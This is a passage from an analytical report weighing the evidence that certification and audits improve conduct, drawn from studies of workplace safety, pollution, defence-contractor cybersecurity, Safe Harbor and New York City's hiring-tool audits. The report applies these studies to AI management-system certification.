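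HITRUST is an American organisation whose security certificates are common in healthcare. It writes the requirements, approves the outside assessors, reviews their work and issues the certificates. Unlike most certifiers, it publishes a breach rate. According to its 2025 *Trust Report*, 0.59% of certified environments had a breach in 2024.

The denominator is the number of certified environments. An environment is the set of systems that a certificate covers, and it may be only one part of a hospital group or software company. If criminals steal patient records through an office email system outside that scope, the certified environment still counts as free of breaches, although patients would regard the theft as a breach of the hospital.

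This makes the figure hard to compare with surveys that ask whether anything happened anywhere in an organisation. Suppose a company has ten separate environments, each with a 0.59% chance of a breach in a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.9941¹⁰ ≈ 5.7%

or nearly ten times the rate for a single environment. The company has become no less secure, but the unit of measurement has changed.

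The breach count depends on certificate holders discovering breaches and reporting them to the organisation that can withdraw their certificates. HITRUST also earns money from certification and uses the low rate to promote it. Neither fact makes the rate false, and HITRUST deserves some credit for publishing a figure that could have embarrassed it. But the report has no comparison group of uncertified environments of similar size, in the same industry and under the same duty to report. Without one, the 0.59% rate cannot show whether certification attracts organisations that are already more secure or makes them more secure. HITRUST now also certifies the security of AI systems, so buyers of AI may soon see similar figures.

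### Size, silence and scrutiny

Larger companies are more attractive targets and have more systems to attack. In the UK government's survey, 74% of businesses with 500 or more employees had experienced an incident other than phishing, compared with 62% of medium-sized ones. Large businesses were also more likely to adhere to ISO/IEC 27001 (24% compared with 16%). Suppose a researcher pooled 1,000 large and 1,000 medium-sized businesses, and adherence made no difference to security. About 69.2% of the adherents would have had an incident, compared with 67.7% of the rest, only because a higher proportion of the adherents were large. This bias is small, but it would grow if the sample also included very small companies, which rarely get certified.

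Unreported breaches can bias the comparison in either direction. Certified companies may notice more of their breaches, and 64% of the Cyber Essentials users surveyed by Pye Tait Consulting agreed that certification helped them recognise a common attack. If two groups each suffer 100 breaches, and the certified group detects 80 while the other detects 50, certification will appear to increase breaches by 60%. Certified companies also have more reason not to report breaches, since they could lose the certificate and the contracts that depend on it. HITRUST's figure is more vulnerable to this underreporting than surveys that promise confidentiality.

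Heavily examined products have more known flaws because more people are looking for them. Thousands of researchers study a widely used operating system, while an obscure certified device may have worse faults that nobody has looked for. Smartcards are nearly absent from the vulnerability database, at least as much because of their makers' reporting habits as because of their security.

All three problems will affect any early count of AI incidents. The best-known holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates include Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and Anthropic, which have many users and get close attention from journalists and researchers. A simple count of reported incidents would probably make certified companies look worse than uncertified ones, even if certification had prevented some harm.

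## Management-system certificates compared with injuries, pollution and compliance

Factories offer better data than computer networks for judging what a certificate is worth. Companies have certified their workplace-safety and environmental management since the 1990s, under standards that, like ISO/IEC 42001, let each company set its own targets. US law requires many workplaces to record injuries and report toxic releases whether or not they hold a certificate, so researchers can follow the same outcome at certified and uncertified sites over many years.

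### Workplace injuries and OHSAS 18001

OHSAS 18001 was a standard for managing health and safety at work, and ISO 45001 has since replaced it. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, matched certifiers' confidential client records with US injury statistics for 1995 to 2016. Ten certification bodies supplied the names and certification dates of just over 1,300 American workplaces, according to *Organisational benefits of having a certified occupational health safety management system*, a podcast about the study. The injury figures come from a government survey of nearly 230,000 randomly chosen workplaces a year, which private employers must answer, so a company cannot omit a bad year by not responding.

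The study estimates selection and treatment effects separately. It estimates the treatment effect by pairing each certified workplace with an uncertified one that looked about equally likely to seek a certificate (propensity score matching), then comparing how injuries changed in the two groups (difference-in-differences). As an invented example, suppose both groups average 10 injuries a year before certification, and afterwards the certified group averages 7.2 and the uncertified group 9. Without certification, injuries in the certified group would presumably also have fallen to 9, so the estimated effect of certification is the drop from 9 to 7.2, or 20%.

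Viswanathan and colleagues estimated a 20% reduction in total injury and illness cases and a 24% reduction in cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties. They also found that the standard attracted workplaces that already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. Both effects benefit a buyer looking for a safer supplier.

Matching cannot rule out every other explanation. A new plant manager might cut injuries and apply for a certificate in the same year, and the reduction would be wrongly attributed to the certificate. Certification may also affect whether companies record an injury, as it may with security breaches. The legal definition of a recordable injury, reproduced in BSI's *EHS Guide to Injury Reduction*, includes any that needs medical treatment beyond first aid or leads to restricted work. Supervisors have some discretion in such cases, so the true benefit could be larger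 or smaller than 20%.

The Harvard study covers one standard in one country. Bureau Veritas, which sells the certificates, overgeneralizes in *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace* when it tells customers that the results apply to all safety management systems. The study is still the best evidence so far that a management-system certificate can accompany a real change in conduct. The companies hired their own auditors, as is usual in commercial certification, so the weakness that the Gujarat experiment exposed does not always make a certificate worthless.

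The study does not show how much the audits contributed. A company that adopted the same safety system and declared its own conformity might have gained as much. The American chemical industry offers a better test of what outside audits add, because it tried self-declaration first and added the audits later.

### Responsible Care as a self-declared programme

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical manufacturers' trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. They required processes but let each company set its own targets. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying by how much. Each year, every company assessed itself and sent the association the result, signed by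 its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a velvet glove with no iron fist, and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with the rest of the industry from 1987 to 1996. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which larger plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals. King and Lenox used 246 chemicals and weighted each by toxicity. For each of 3,606 plants, they calculated expected emissions from the plant's size and branch of the industry, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that figure.

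Members polluted more than expected and tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry. Edelman found the same kind of adverse selection among websites with the TRUSTe seal. King and Lenox suggest that dirty companies had the most to gain from a programme that made them look like everyone else.

Members did not catch up either. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members but only about two points for members. Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that the programme had not caused.

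King and Lenox are cautious about saying that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement. In the study's main comparison, which measured improvement relative to the industry, members lagged significantly. The difference was no longer significant once the study allowed for fixed differences between companies, though that test relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than others, which would make them look dirtier than they were. And the programme may have pushed non-members to improve by drawing the attention of regulators and campaigners to them. None of these explanations would have given a buyer a reason to prefer a member.

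### Responsible Care with compulsory certification

In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that members would need certificates from independent, accredited auditors. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. Auditors visited each member's headquarters and a sample of its plants. Members could choose a certificate for Responsible Care alone or one that also covered ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King's own account from the Tuck School of Business, cites a federal government report crediting his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

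The reform made possible something close to a before-and-after test of third-party certification, within one industry and programme and using the same public register of emissions. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in emissions at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. The result held under several statistical models, including ones that accounted for companies' reasons for joining the programme.

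"No discernible effect" could mean that certification had no effect or that the test was too weak to detect one. A preliminary draft, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), gives enough detail to judge which. Its sample was somewhat larger, with 935 plants, 409 of which belonged to members. The ranges in the table are calculated from its standard errors.

| Measure of air emissions in the draft | Estimated effect of certification | 95% range |
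|---|---|---|
| Pounds per plant per year | 27,600 lower | 57,500 lower to 2,300 higher |
| Proportional change | 5% higher | 12% lower to 26% higher |

The draft's proportional results make an average pollution reduction as large as the 20% fall in injuries unlikely. The estimate in pounds is more favorable to certification, probably because it gives the most weight to the biggest polluters. Member plants released about 162,000 pounds a year on average, but the median plant released only about 16,000. Certification may therefore have helped at a few very dirty plants and changed little at the rest. In Gujarat, too, the dirtiest plants made nearly all the improvement.

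By 2010, emissions at members' plants were about 12% lower than the comparison with other plants would predict, although the draft does not test whether the difference is statistically significant. This may be a late effect, since management systems might take several years to reduce emissions. But it could also reflect the deep recession and recovery of 2009 and 2010, when large companies may have cut production at different times from small ones.

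Several features of the test could hide a modest benefit. The draft counts every member as certified from 2005, although some had until the end of 2007 to finish. Companies knew in 2002 that certification was coming and may have started to improve before the "after" period began. The researchers had no membership lists for 2002 to 2004, so they assumed that companies listed in both 2001 and 2005 had stayed members throughout. Some plants in the comparison group may have held ISO 14001 certificates, and the draft does not adjust for this. The earlier period was also not purely one of self-declaration, because members could volunteer for peer review from 1996.

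Certification may also have added little because regulators already required most of what the auditors checked. Quality Digest reported in 2006 that only 25% of Responsible Care still went beyond the law in 2002, compared with 87% in 1988.

*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) applied the same comparison to accidents at 1,136 chemical plants over the same years, and similarly found no significant change in their frequency or severity. Accidents are rare, so this test could easily miss a modest improvement.

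The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview* now promotes the audits with the words "Don't just take our word for it". The audits give outsiders better reason to believe that members have the required management systems, but the emissions data are not good evidence that the audits made the average plant cleaner.

The chemical results may differ from those for OHSAS 18001 because the workplaces in the injury study chose to seek a certificate, while chemical companies had to get one or leave their trade association. A company that wants only to keep its membership has reason to do the minimum. The two studies also measure different things, so comparing them cannot show whether compulsion weakens the effect. But a regulator or large customer that plans to require ISO/IEC 42001 certificates should give more weight to the chemical results, because it would also be forcing companies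 to certify.

### ISO 14001 and air-pollution law

ISO 14001 requires a company to commit to obeying environmental law, but the company can keep its certificate without showing an improvement. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) tested whether certified plants complied better. It covered 3,709 American plants subject to the Clean Air Act, 151 of them certified by the end of 2001, and measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each plant spent out of compliance.

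Before any adjustment, certified plants were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and other plants 12.5%, a difference of only about four days a year. After adjusting for past violations, inspections, size, industry and the kinds of plant that seek certification, Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification cut the time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, which they put at about 25 days a year.

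The adjusted effect is seven times the simple gap, which makes sense only if worse plants were more likely to certify. In the terms used at the start, with figures in percentage points:

1.1 (gap) = 7.7 (treatment) − 6.6 (selection)

Without certificates, these plants would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time. Consistent with this, the study found that plants with mixed records were more likely to certify than those that always or never complied. Frequently inspected plants were also more likely to certify. Buyers would have gained almost nothing by using the certificate to pick law-abiding suppliers, but might have gained a good deal by asking existing suppliers to get certified.

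The study's summary gives 11.4% as the average for all plants, which cannot be right if the uncertified 96% averaged 12.5%. One of the numbers is probably mislabelled, so the size of the selection effect is only approximate.

The adjustment also relies on the assumption that a plant's emissions affect its compliance only by changing how likely it is to seek a certificate. This is debatable because a plant with more emissions may have more rules to break, though Potoski and Prakash report that their result does not depend on the assumption. They also could not tell which other voluntary programmes the plants had joined.

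Regulators' attitudes may also affect the result, because regulators decide whether a plant is out of compliance. One Wisconsin official told the researchers that ISO 14001 was the "gold standard" of its kind, although very few regulators would give certified plants an automatic pass. If inspectors gave those plants the benefit of the doubt even occasionally, some of the 25 days would reflect leniency towards certified plants.

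### Emissions under ISO 14001

A plant can break the rules by filing a report late, and it can pollute heavily within its permit, so better compliance does not necessarily mean less pollution. In another study, *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash looked at emissions from over 3,000 plants and found that certified plants reduced them more than uncertified ones. Vidovic and colleagues note that Michael Toffel, who later co-wrote the injury study, reached the same conclusion in 2006 with a different method.

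King, Lenox and Ann Terlaak reached a less favourable conclusion in 2005. As Vidovic and colleagues summarise it, outsiders could take an ISO 14001 certificate as a sign that a company was working on its management system, but certification was not associated with lower emissions. If anything, certified plants improved slightly more slowly. Critics of management-system standards would expect this result, in which companies have their paperwork in order but pollute no less.

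The disagreement may come partly from averaging over very different plants. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, examined American makers of transport equipment and estimated the effect separately for sites with low and high releases. Certification reduced on-site toxic releases only among the top 10% of polluters. It did not reduce off-site releases, so a company could meet a target for its own site and still send as much waste elsewhere. An AI vendor could similarly improve the figures its auditors read while the harm continued at its customers' offices.

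Some of the earliest studies reported much larger benefits, but they are poor evidence. Two that Vidovic and colleagues criticise used questionnaires for both the certification data and the environmental results, and the people who answered had probably helped decide to seek the certificate. Many claims about the benefits of AI certification rest on the same kind of survey.

Toffel and Michael Russo each found that early adopters of ISO 14001 performed better than later ones. Companies that hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates today are also early adopters, so even if they turn out to be unusually careful, companies that certify later may not be.

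### Which auditors record more violations

An average across certified companies doesn't show how their auditors differ. Large clothing and electronics brands pay for audits of working conditions in their suppliers' factories, and the results can be used to compare auditors. Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed thousands of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016) to see how many violations of the buyers' codes of conduct each audit team recorded, on matters such as working hours, pay and fire safety.

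Better-trained and more experienced audit teams recorded more violations. All-male teams recorded fewer than teams that included women. Teams also recorded fewer when a member had audited the same factory before, and when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer. The payment result agrees with the Gujarat experiment, although payment arrangements were not randomly assigned here.

These figures count the violations auditors recorded, with no independent list of those they should have found. A buyer might send its best team to the factories it trusts least, and that team would record more violations partly because those factories had more. A returning auditor may record fewer because the factory fixed what she reported last time, because she has grown friendly with the managers, or because she has stopped looking in places where she found nothing before. Statistical controls can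 reduce these problems but not remove them. The most convincing reading is that the same factory can get a noticeably different report depending on who visits.

That finding supports the general idea behind the competence rules in ISO/IEC 42006, but not any particular minimum number of hours or days. It also doesn't show whether experience of auditing or of AI matters more. Until someone repeats the study with AI auditors, a certifier would do well to include both kinds of experience on every team.

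The finding about repeat visits raises a concern about management-system certification, where the same auditor can return to a client for each surveillance audit. But it helps for an auditor to know a company like Larkfield, because its software takes time to understand. A sensible compromise would be to keep one auditor who knows the company and replace another each year. Larkfield's customers could ask how many times the lead auditor has visited before.

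Even a well-qualified auditor's strictness varies during the day. Ibanez and Toffel's *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020) found that a restaurant's food-safety inspection result depended partly on the inspector's schedule. Inspectors cited fewer violations as their working day went on, and fewer when a visit could keep them past their usual finishing time. They cited more after visiting a place with many violations.

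An AI audit lasts several days at one company, so these effects may be weaker or take another form. An auditor who reaches the validation records late on the last afternoon has a strong reason not to start a new line of questions. A certifier could schedule that review for the first morning at no extra cost. Accreditation assessors could cheaply check whether the pattern exists in AI certification by comparing how many nonconformities each auditor records and at what stage of the audit.

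### From factories to AI companies

The factory studies were possible because the law required factories to report the data. King and Lenox remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is currently one of them. No AI vendor has to answer a yearly survey of the harm its products caused, and outsiders rarely know how many people a system affected, so they cannot calculate a rate from the incidents they hear about. The EU AI Act includes a duty for providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. That will help, but a list of serious incidents is much narrower than a count of every injury that needed more than first aid.

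Victims are also harder to identify than injured workers. A worker who breaks an arm knows it, and so does the employer, but an applicant whom Larkfield's software ranks too low receives the same rejection as other unsuccessful applicants. The harm occurs at Larkfield's customers, outside the premises that its auditors visit.

Sparse records make a real effect hard to detect. Suppose certification prevents 20% of incidents, as in the injury study, and incidents happen independently at a steady average rate. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level would need roughly this much data:

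| Recorded incidents per uncertified company per year | Company-years needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 | 70 |
| 1 | 350 |
| 0.1 | 3,500 |

If each company recorded five incidents a year, 35 certified companies and 35 similar uncertified ones would provide enough data in two years. If only one in 50 of those incidents became public, the recorded rate would fall to 0.1 per company a year, and the same study would need 1,750 companies in each group. Real companies differ more than this calculation assumes, so an actual study would need even more. A finding of "no significant difference" from the first few dozen certified AI companies would therefore mean very little.

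AI systems can also change faster than chemical plants, which can make audits and past records less useful for predicting their behavior. A chemical plant runs much the same equipment for years, and King and Lenox note that emissions often stay flat until the company installs a new process. An audit is therefore a fair guide to how the plant will operate months later. Plants that broke the Clean Air Act's rules in 1995 and 1996 were still more likely to be breaking them in 2000 and 2001, so researchers could use past conduct to match similar plants. Larkfield may replace its model several times between two audits, and its incident record from five years ago would describe software that no longer exists.

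An AI company's management system changes more slowly than its models, so researchers could match companies on their testing and release practices as well as on their past incidents. But those practices are visible mainly to auditors. If the benefits of certification take four or five years to appear, as the draft study of Responsible Care tentatively suggests, researchers will also be measuring its effect on several generations of models at once.

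Finally, the factories had inspectors, and Potoski and Prakash explicitly do not claim that ISO 14001 would still work if the law behind it were weaker. King and Lenox make a similar point about the nuclear industry's self-regulation, which another scholar judged highly successful. The operators' association could reveal a plant's poor results to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Larkfield's auditors have no comparable regulator to report to.

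## What inspectors found when they checked self-declared claims

The factory studies followed companies that had hired auditors. In other markets, companies declared their own conformity and inspectors checked the claims afterwards. The share of claims found to be false depends partly on how inspectors chose their cases, because those who follow up tips will find a higher share than those who check a whole register.

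### Defence contractors and their scores

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, buys from about 200,000 companies. Those that handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, must meet the 110 security requirements in NIST Special Publication (SP) 800-171. A contract clause has required this since 2017, according to *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* (2026), a guide from BDO, an accounting firm that also sells compliance services.

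At first, contractors accepted the clause and hardly anyone checked whether they complied. The Defense Secretary asked for an audit after contractors reported 248 cyber incidents in a little over three years. The inspectors selected 26 contractors but could evaluate only nine, according to *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019) from NDIA, a defence trade association. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) concluded that contractors did not consistently meet the requirements. *Uncontrolled Information* (2019), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists multifactor authentication, strong passwords and removable media among the common gaps. Inside Defense reported that the military services had no process for verifying contractors' security.

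Nine contractors are too few to estimate a failure rate. In 2019, Cybersecurity Ventures published a larger dataset from a firm that assesses contractors. None of the companies the firm assessed met every requirement. On average they met 39% of the requirements, and large companies met nearly 60%. These contractors knew about the clause and wanted to comply, so the typical contractor was probably doing worse.

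Many contractors were ignorant or careless rather than dishonest. In a survey by the same trade association, fewer than 60% of respondents had read the clause, and half of those who had read it found it hard to understand.

In late 2020 the department began to require a score. A contractor that meets all 110 requirements scores 110, and it loses one, three or five points for each one it doesn't meet. The lowest possible score is −203. Slides from the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, DIBCAC (2020), describe three levels of confidence in a score. Confidence is "basic" if the contractor assessed itself, "medium" if government assessors reviewed its documents, and "high" if they also watched the controls in operation.

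### Two settlements

LOGZONE, a contractor in Huntsville, Alabama, reported a perfect score of 110 in October 2021. Government assessors scored it at −170 in 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Since no requirement is worth more than five points, the 280-point difference means LOGZONE must have fallen short on at least 56 of the 110 requirements.

The False Claims Act penalises companies that knowingly submit false claims for government money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth but not an honest mistake. The Justice Department alleged that LOGZONE had lacked required controls from May 2021 to March 2025, which would mean the low score was not simply a decline after an accurate report. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ's LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations* explains that the department also alleged the company knew about the gaps.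 In June 2026 LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144. 256 Today's *DOJ's Huntsville cybersecurity settlement sends message to defense contractors* puts the value of the two Navy contracts at about $680,000 and notes that the settlement resolves allegations only.

An earlier case shows how an honest error can become a false claim. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 its consultant told it that the true score was −142. The first report might have been a mistake, but MORSECORP did not correct it until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. It paid $4.6 million in 2025.

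A whistleblower exposed MORSECORP, and a government assessment exposed LOGZONE. Neither case shows how common such scores are, because prosecutors pursue the worst cases they can prove. The DoD Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) is a good guide to what goes wrong, but it is also a poor guide to how often. According to JD Supra, it draws on five audits and on support for five fraud investigations, so some of the companies it covers were already under suspicion.

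Contractors do admit to shortcomings. CyberSheath's *2026 State of The Defense Industrial Base* (2026), a survey of 302 contractors commissioned by a compliance vendor, found an average self-reported score of 51. The average would be much higher if most contractors just entered the maximum of 110. The survey also found that confidence in these claims had fallen to its lowest level yet, though the vendor has an interest in that finding because it sells help with compliance.

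### The move to outside assessors, and the pause

The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to verify what contractors had been declaring, and simplified it in 2024. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes CMMC's three levels.

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses it under the full programme |
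|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An accredited outside firm every three years if the information is defence-related, otherwise the contractor |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 110, plus 24 more | DIBCAC, every three years |

Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and relies mainly on self-assessment. Phase II would have required outside certification in new contracts from 10 November 2026, but the department suspended it on 13 July. For now, programme offices may require only self-assessments in new contracts, and the government checks selected contractors itself. Companies that already hold certificates keep them.

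The Department of War gave a task force 60 days to recommend changes that would lower barriers for small businesses. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause. Contractors that expected to pay for the assessments had good reason to write in, so the responses are not a fair poll of the industry. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps.

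Cost was the main complaint. The department's estimates, which GAO reproduces, range from $4,042 to $117,768 depending on the type of assessment. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, cites a Small Business Administration estimate of about $593,800 for a small firm. The Small Business Administration's figure is so much higher that it presumably includes the work of meeting the requirements, which contractors have had to do since 2017 regardless of certification. The Cyber AB, the programme's accreditation body, said that when it prepared for an assessment it had to pay for an outside security provider, special software licences, a practice assessment and staff time spent on documents.

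GAO worried that there would be too few assessors. In December 2025 there were 92 authorised firms and 633 certified assessors. By August 2026, The Cyber AB (2026) counted over 110 firms, more than 1,100 assessors and about 2,000 certified contractors. Two compliance vendors blame slow certification on contractors rather than a shortage of assessors. ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck* reports 125 certifications in February, against a capacity of 1,496. Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren't Ready* (2026) reports 279 in June, the most in any month since the rollout began.

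The department estimated in its 2024 rule that about 77,000 companies would eventually need outside certification. Certifying them all once every three years would take about 2,100 assessments a month. Assessors' capacity in February was more than ten times what contractors used but still about 30% short of what the full programme would need, so both sides can be right. The number of assessors has since grown quickly enough that the shortage might never have happened.

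### What happens when a company invites the assessor

In a survey reported by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, 63% of contractors that had been through an outside assessment said they passed at the first attempt. More than a third did not, although 97% had used an adviser or service provider to prepare. A company has little reason to book an assessment it knows it will fail, which suggests that many of those that failed had made honest mistakes about their own compliance. However, a first failure may involve only a few requirements, and the survey relies on the contractors' own accounts.

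The Cyber AB had the same experience. It admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and the government assessment that followed. It blames a conflict of interest, since security staff who report gaps are reporting on their own work. The Cyber AB benefits from outside certification, and the admission supports its case for it, but the explanation is sensible. Larkfield's compliance team would have the same conflict if it assessed its own testing programme for the chief executive.

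Defence contractors had a detailed list of compulsory controls and still misread it. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such list, so two honest people could disagree even more about whether Larkfield conforms.

### Safe Harbor

Under the Safe Harbor arrangement, which ran from 2000 to 2015, American companies could receive personal data from the European Union if they declared each year to the US Commerce Department that they followed a set of privacy principles. Chris Connolly of Galexia, an Australian consultancy, checked the department's whole public list for *The US Safe Harbor: Fact or Fiction?* (2008). Because Connolly did not start with suspects, the review is better evidence of how often self-declared claims are false than the defence investigations are.

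Connolly removed duplicates, defunct companies and lapsed registrations from the list's 1,597 entries, which left 1,109 current members. Only 348 of those, or 31%, met even the basic requirements. A common fault was failing to offer the required independent and affordable way to resolve disputes. Some members named none, and others named a service that an ordinary person could not afford.

Connolly also found 206 organisations that claimed on their websites to be members when they were not. Some had probably forgotten to renew and left an old sentence in a privacy policy. The claim is still false, and a customer who relies on it has no protection, but a reminder might fix it more cheaply than a lawsuit. An unaffordable complaints service is harder to classify, because a company could have believed that naming any recognised arbitrator was enough.

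The review covered what outsiders could see, mostly privacy policies and complaints procedures. It did not examine how companies handled data internally, so some of the 348 may have broken other principles, and some companies with poor policies may have treated data well.

The Federal Trade Commission brought its first Safe Harbor cases in 2009, nine years after the arrangement began. In January 2014 it announced settlements with 12 companies, including three American football teams, that had let their membership lapse but still claimed it. The companies agreed not to misrepresent their membership again and paid no fines. By then Connolly had counted 427 false claims of membership, about twice as many as in 2008. The EU's Court of Justice struck Safe Harbor down in October 2015, chiefly because of American government surveillance, so its end does not prove that self-declaration had failed.

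### Electrical goods

In Europe, the manufacturer of a kettle or lamp normally declares that the product meets the safety rules and adds the CE mark without an outside test. The trade association for testing and certification companies, now called TIC Council, ran a series of surveys of such goods between 2014 and 2016. It reported safety-critical faults in 17% of the self-declared products and in fewer than 1% of those with third-party certificates.

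The association's members bought and tested the goods, and they also sell the certificates that came out so well. Nor were the shop purchases a random sample of everything on sale. If the self-declared goods were mostly cheap imports and the certified ones established brands, part of the gap would be a selection effect. A fair test would compare products of the same type and price, without telling the laboratory which were certified. A seventeenfold difference is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't show how much certification would improve the cheap imports.

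Official data are not enough to settle the question. In 2024, national authorities sent 4,137 alerts about dangerous products through Safety Gate, the EU's warning system, and about a tenth concerned electrical appliances. Authorities look for products they already suspect, and the alerts don't show how many safe appliances were on sale or compare self-declared goods with certified ones. They do confirm that dangerous appliances reach shops with a manufacturer's declaration attached, and that inspectors find some of them.

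Inspectors can at least buy a lamp and test it, which they could not easily do with Larkfield's software.

### Hiring tools in New York City

The evidence closest to Larkfield's own market comes from New York City. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose among applicants must have an independent auditor test those tools for bias each year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that the tool is being used.

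The audit is independent, but each employer decides whether it needs one, much as providers first classify their own systems under the EU AI Act. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly. If a recruiter gives Larkfield's ranking no more weight than an interview, the employer may conclude that the law does not apply. The employer does not have to publish or explain that conclusion.

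For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit that the students could find.

Not all of the 95% necessarily broke the law, because some employers use no such tool, some had decided that theirs was exempt, and others may have published a report that the students did not find. The researchers call the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these cases from violations. Unlike a defence contractor that reports a score, an employer that publishes nothing has made no claim that anyone could disprove.

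The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city relied on complaints, which rejected applicants can rarely make, and had received only two in about two years. Auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, and staff sent three quarters of the calls to the wrong place.

The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32, they found at least 17 potential cases, though some might not hold up as violations. Since the companies were the same, the difference came from how the teams reviewed them. A low number of reported violations may therefore reflect weak inspection as much as good behaviour.

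### Could spot checks make self-declaration reliable?

Universal certification requires paying for an audit of every company, including the honest ones. Random checks with penalties could cost much less if companies feared them. The defence figures allow a rough estimate of how many checks that would take.

Suppose a contractor can save $150,000 by claiming controls it does not have, and that a check always exposes the lie. If getting caught costs $507,144, as it cost LOGZONE, lying pays unless the chance of a check exceeds

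150,000 / 507,144 ≈ 30%

For 77,000 companies, that means about 7,700 checks a year over a three-year cycle. If every company needed a certificate, there would be about 25,700 audits a year. The False Claims Act allows damages of up to three times the government's loss. If a court counted all $680,000 of LOGZONE's contracts as the loss and tripled it, the penalty would be $2.04 million. The necessary chance of a check would then fall to about 7%, and 1,900 checks a year would be enough.

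However, if skipping the controls saved a company as much as the Small Business Administration's figure of $593,800, a penalty of LOGZONE's size would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. A small company may also be unable to pay $2 million, in which case a larger fine would not deter it any further. Prosecutors must also prove knowledge, so some companies that lied will escape because their false claims look like honest mistakes.

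Penalties do little to prevent honest misreading, since a company that believes it complies doesn't expect to be penalized. It needs clearer requirements and a chance to find out that it is wrong. The department's scoring system has improved in this respect. BDO explains that contractors must now mark every requirement as met or not met, and that the system calculates the score and keeps the record for six years. Contractors therefore have to consider each requirement, and an inspector can later ask for the evidence behind a particular answer. But the system also rejects scores below 88, which tempts a contractor with a score of 80 to change its answers.

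PreVeil, a vendor with many small contractors among its customers, proposes that small firms assess themselves with auditable evidence and face penalties for false answers, while larger firms get certified. The Cyber AB replies that the government could never build a large enough inspection force. The government probably couldn't inspect every firm, but random checks wouldn't require it to. It has not properly tested whether such checks and penalties deter false declarations in defence contracting, because for years it checked few of the declarations it asked for.

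Spot checks on AI vendors would first need a claim precise enough to test, such as a signed declaration or the answers in a public register. A law like New York's could also require employers that decide it does not apply to them to file their reasons, so that inspectors could sample those too. The inspectors would need to be skilled, or they might report one problem where there are 17. Even then, a check after the fact comes too late for applicants the software has already rejected.

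## Reported failures of certified companies and their auditors

Hiring an outside auditor removes the most obvious weakness of self-declaration, but outside auditors also miss problems, and critics accuse a few of never inspecting at all. Case histories can show how certification fails but not how often, because people usually investigate a certificate only after something has gone wrong. Audits that prevent harm, such as by making a factory unlock its fire exits, go unreported.

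### Delve's ready-made audit reports

Delve is an American start-up whose software helps companies prepare for audits. It had over 1,000 customers in January 2026 and had raised money the previous July at a $300 million valuation, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Many of its customers wanted a SOC 2 report, which American businesses often demand before they trust a software supplier with their data.

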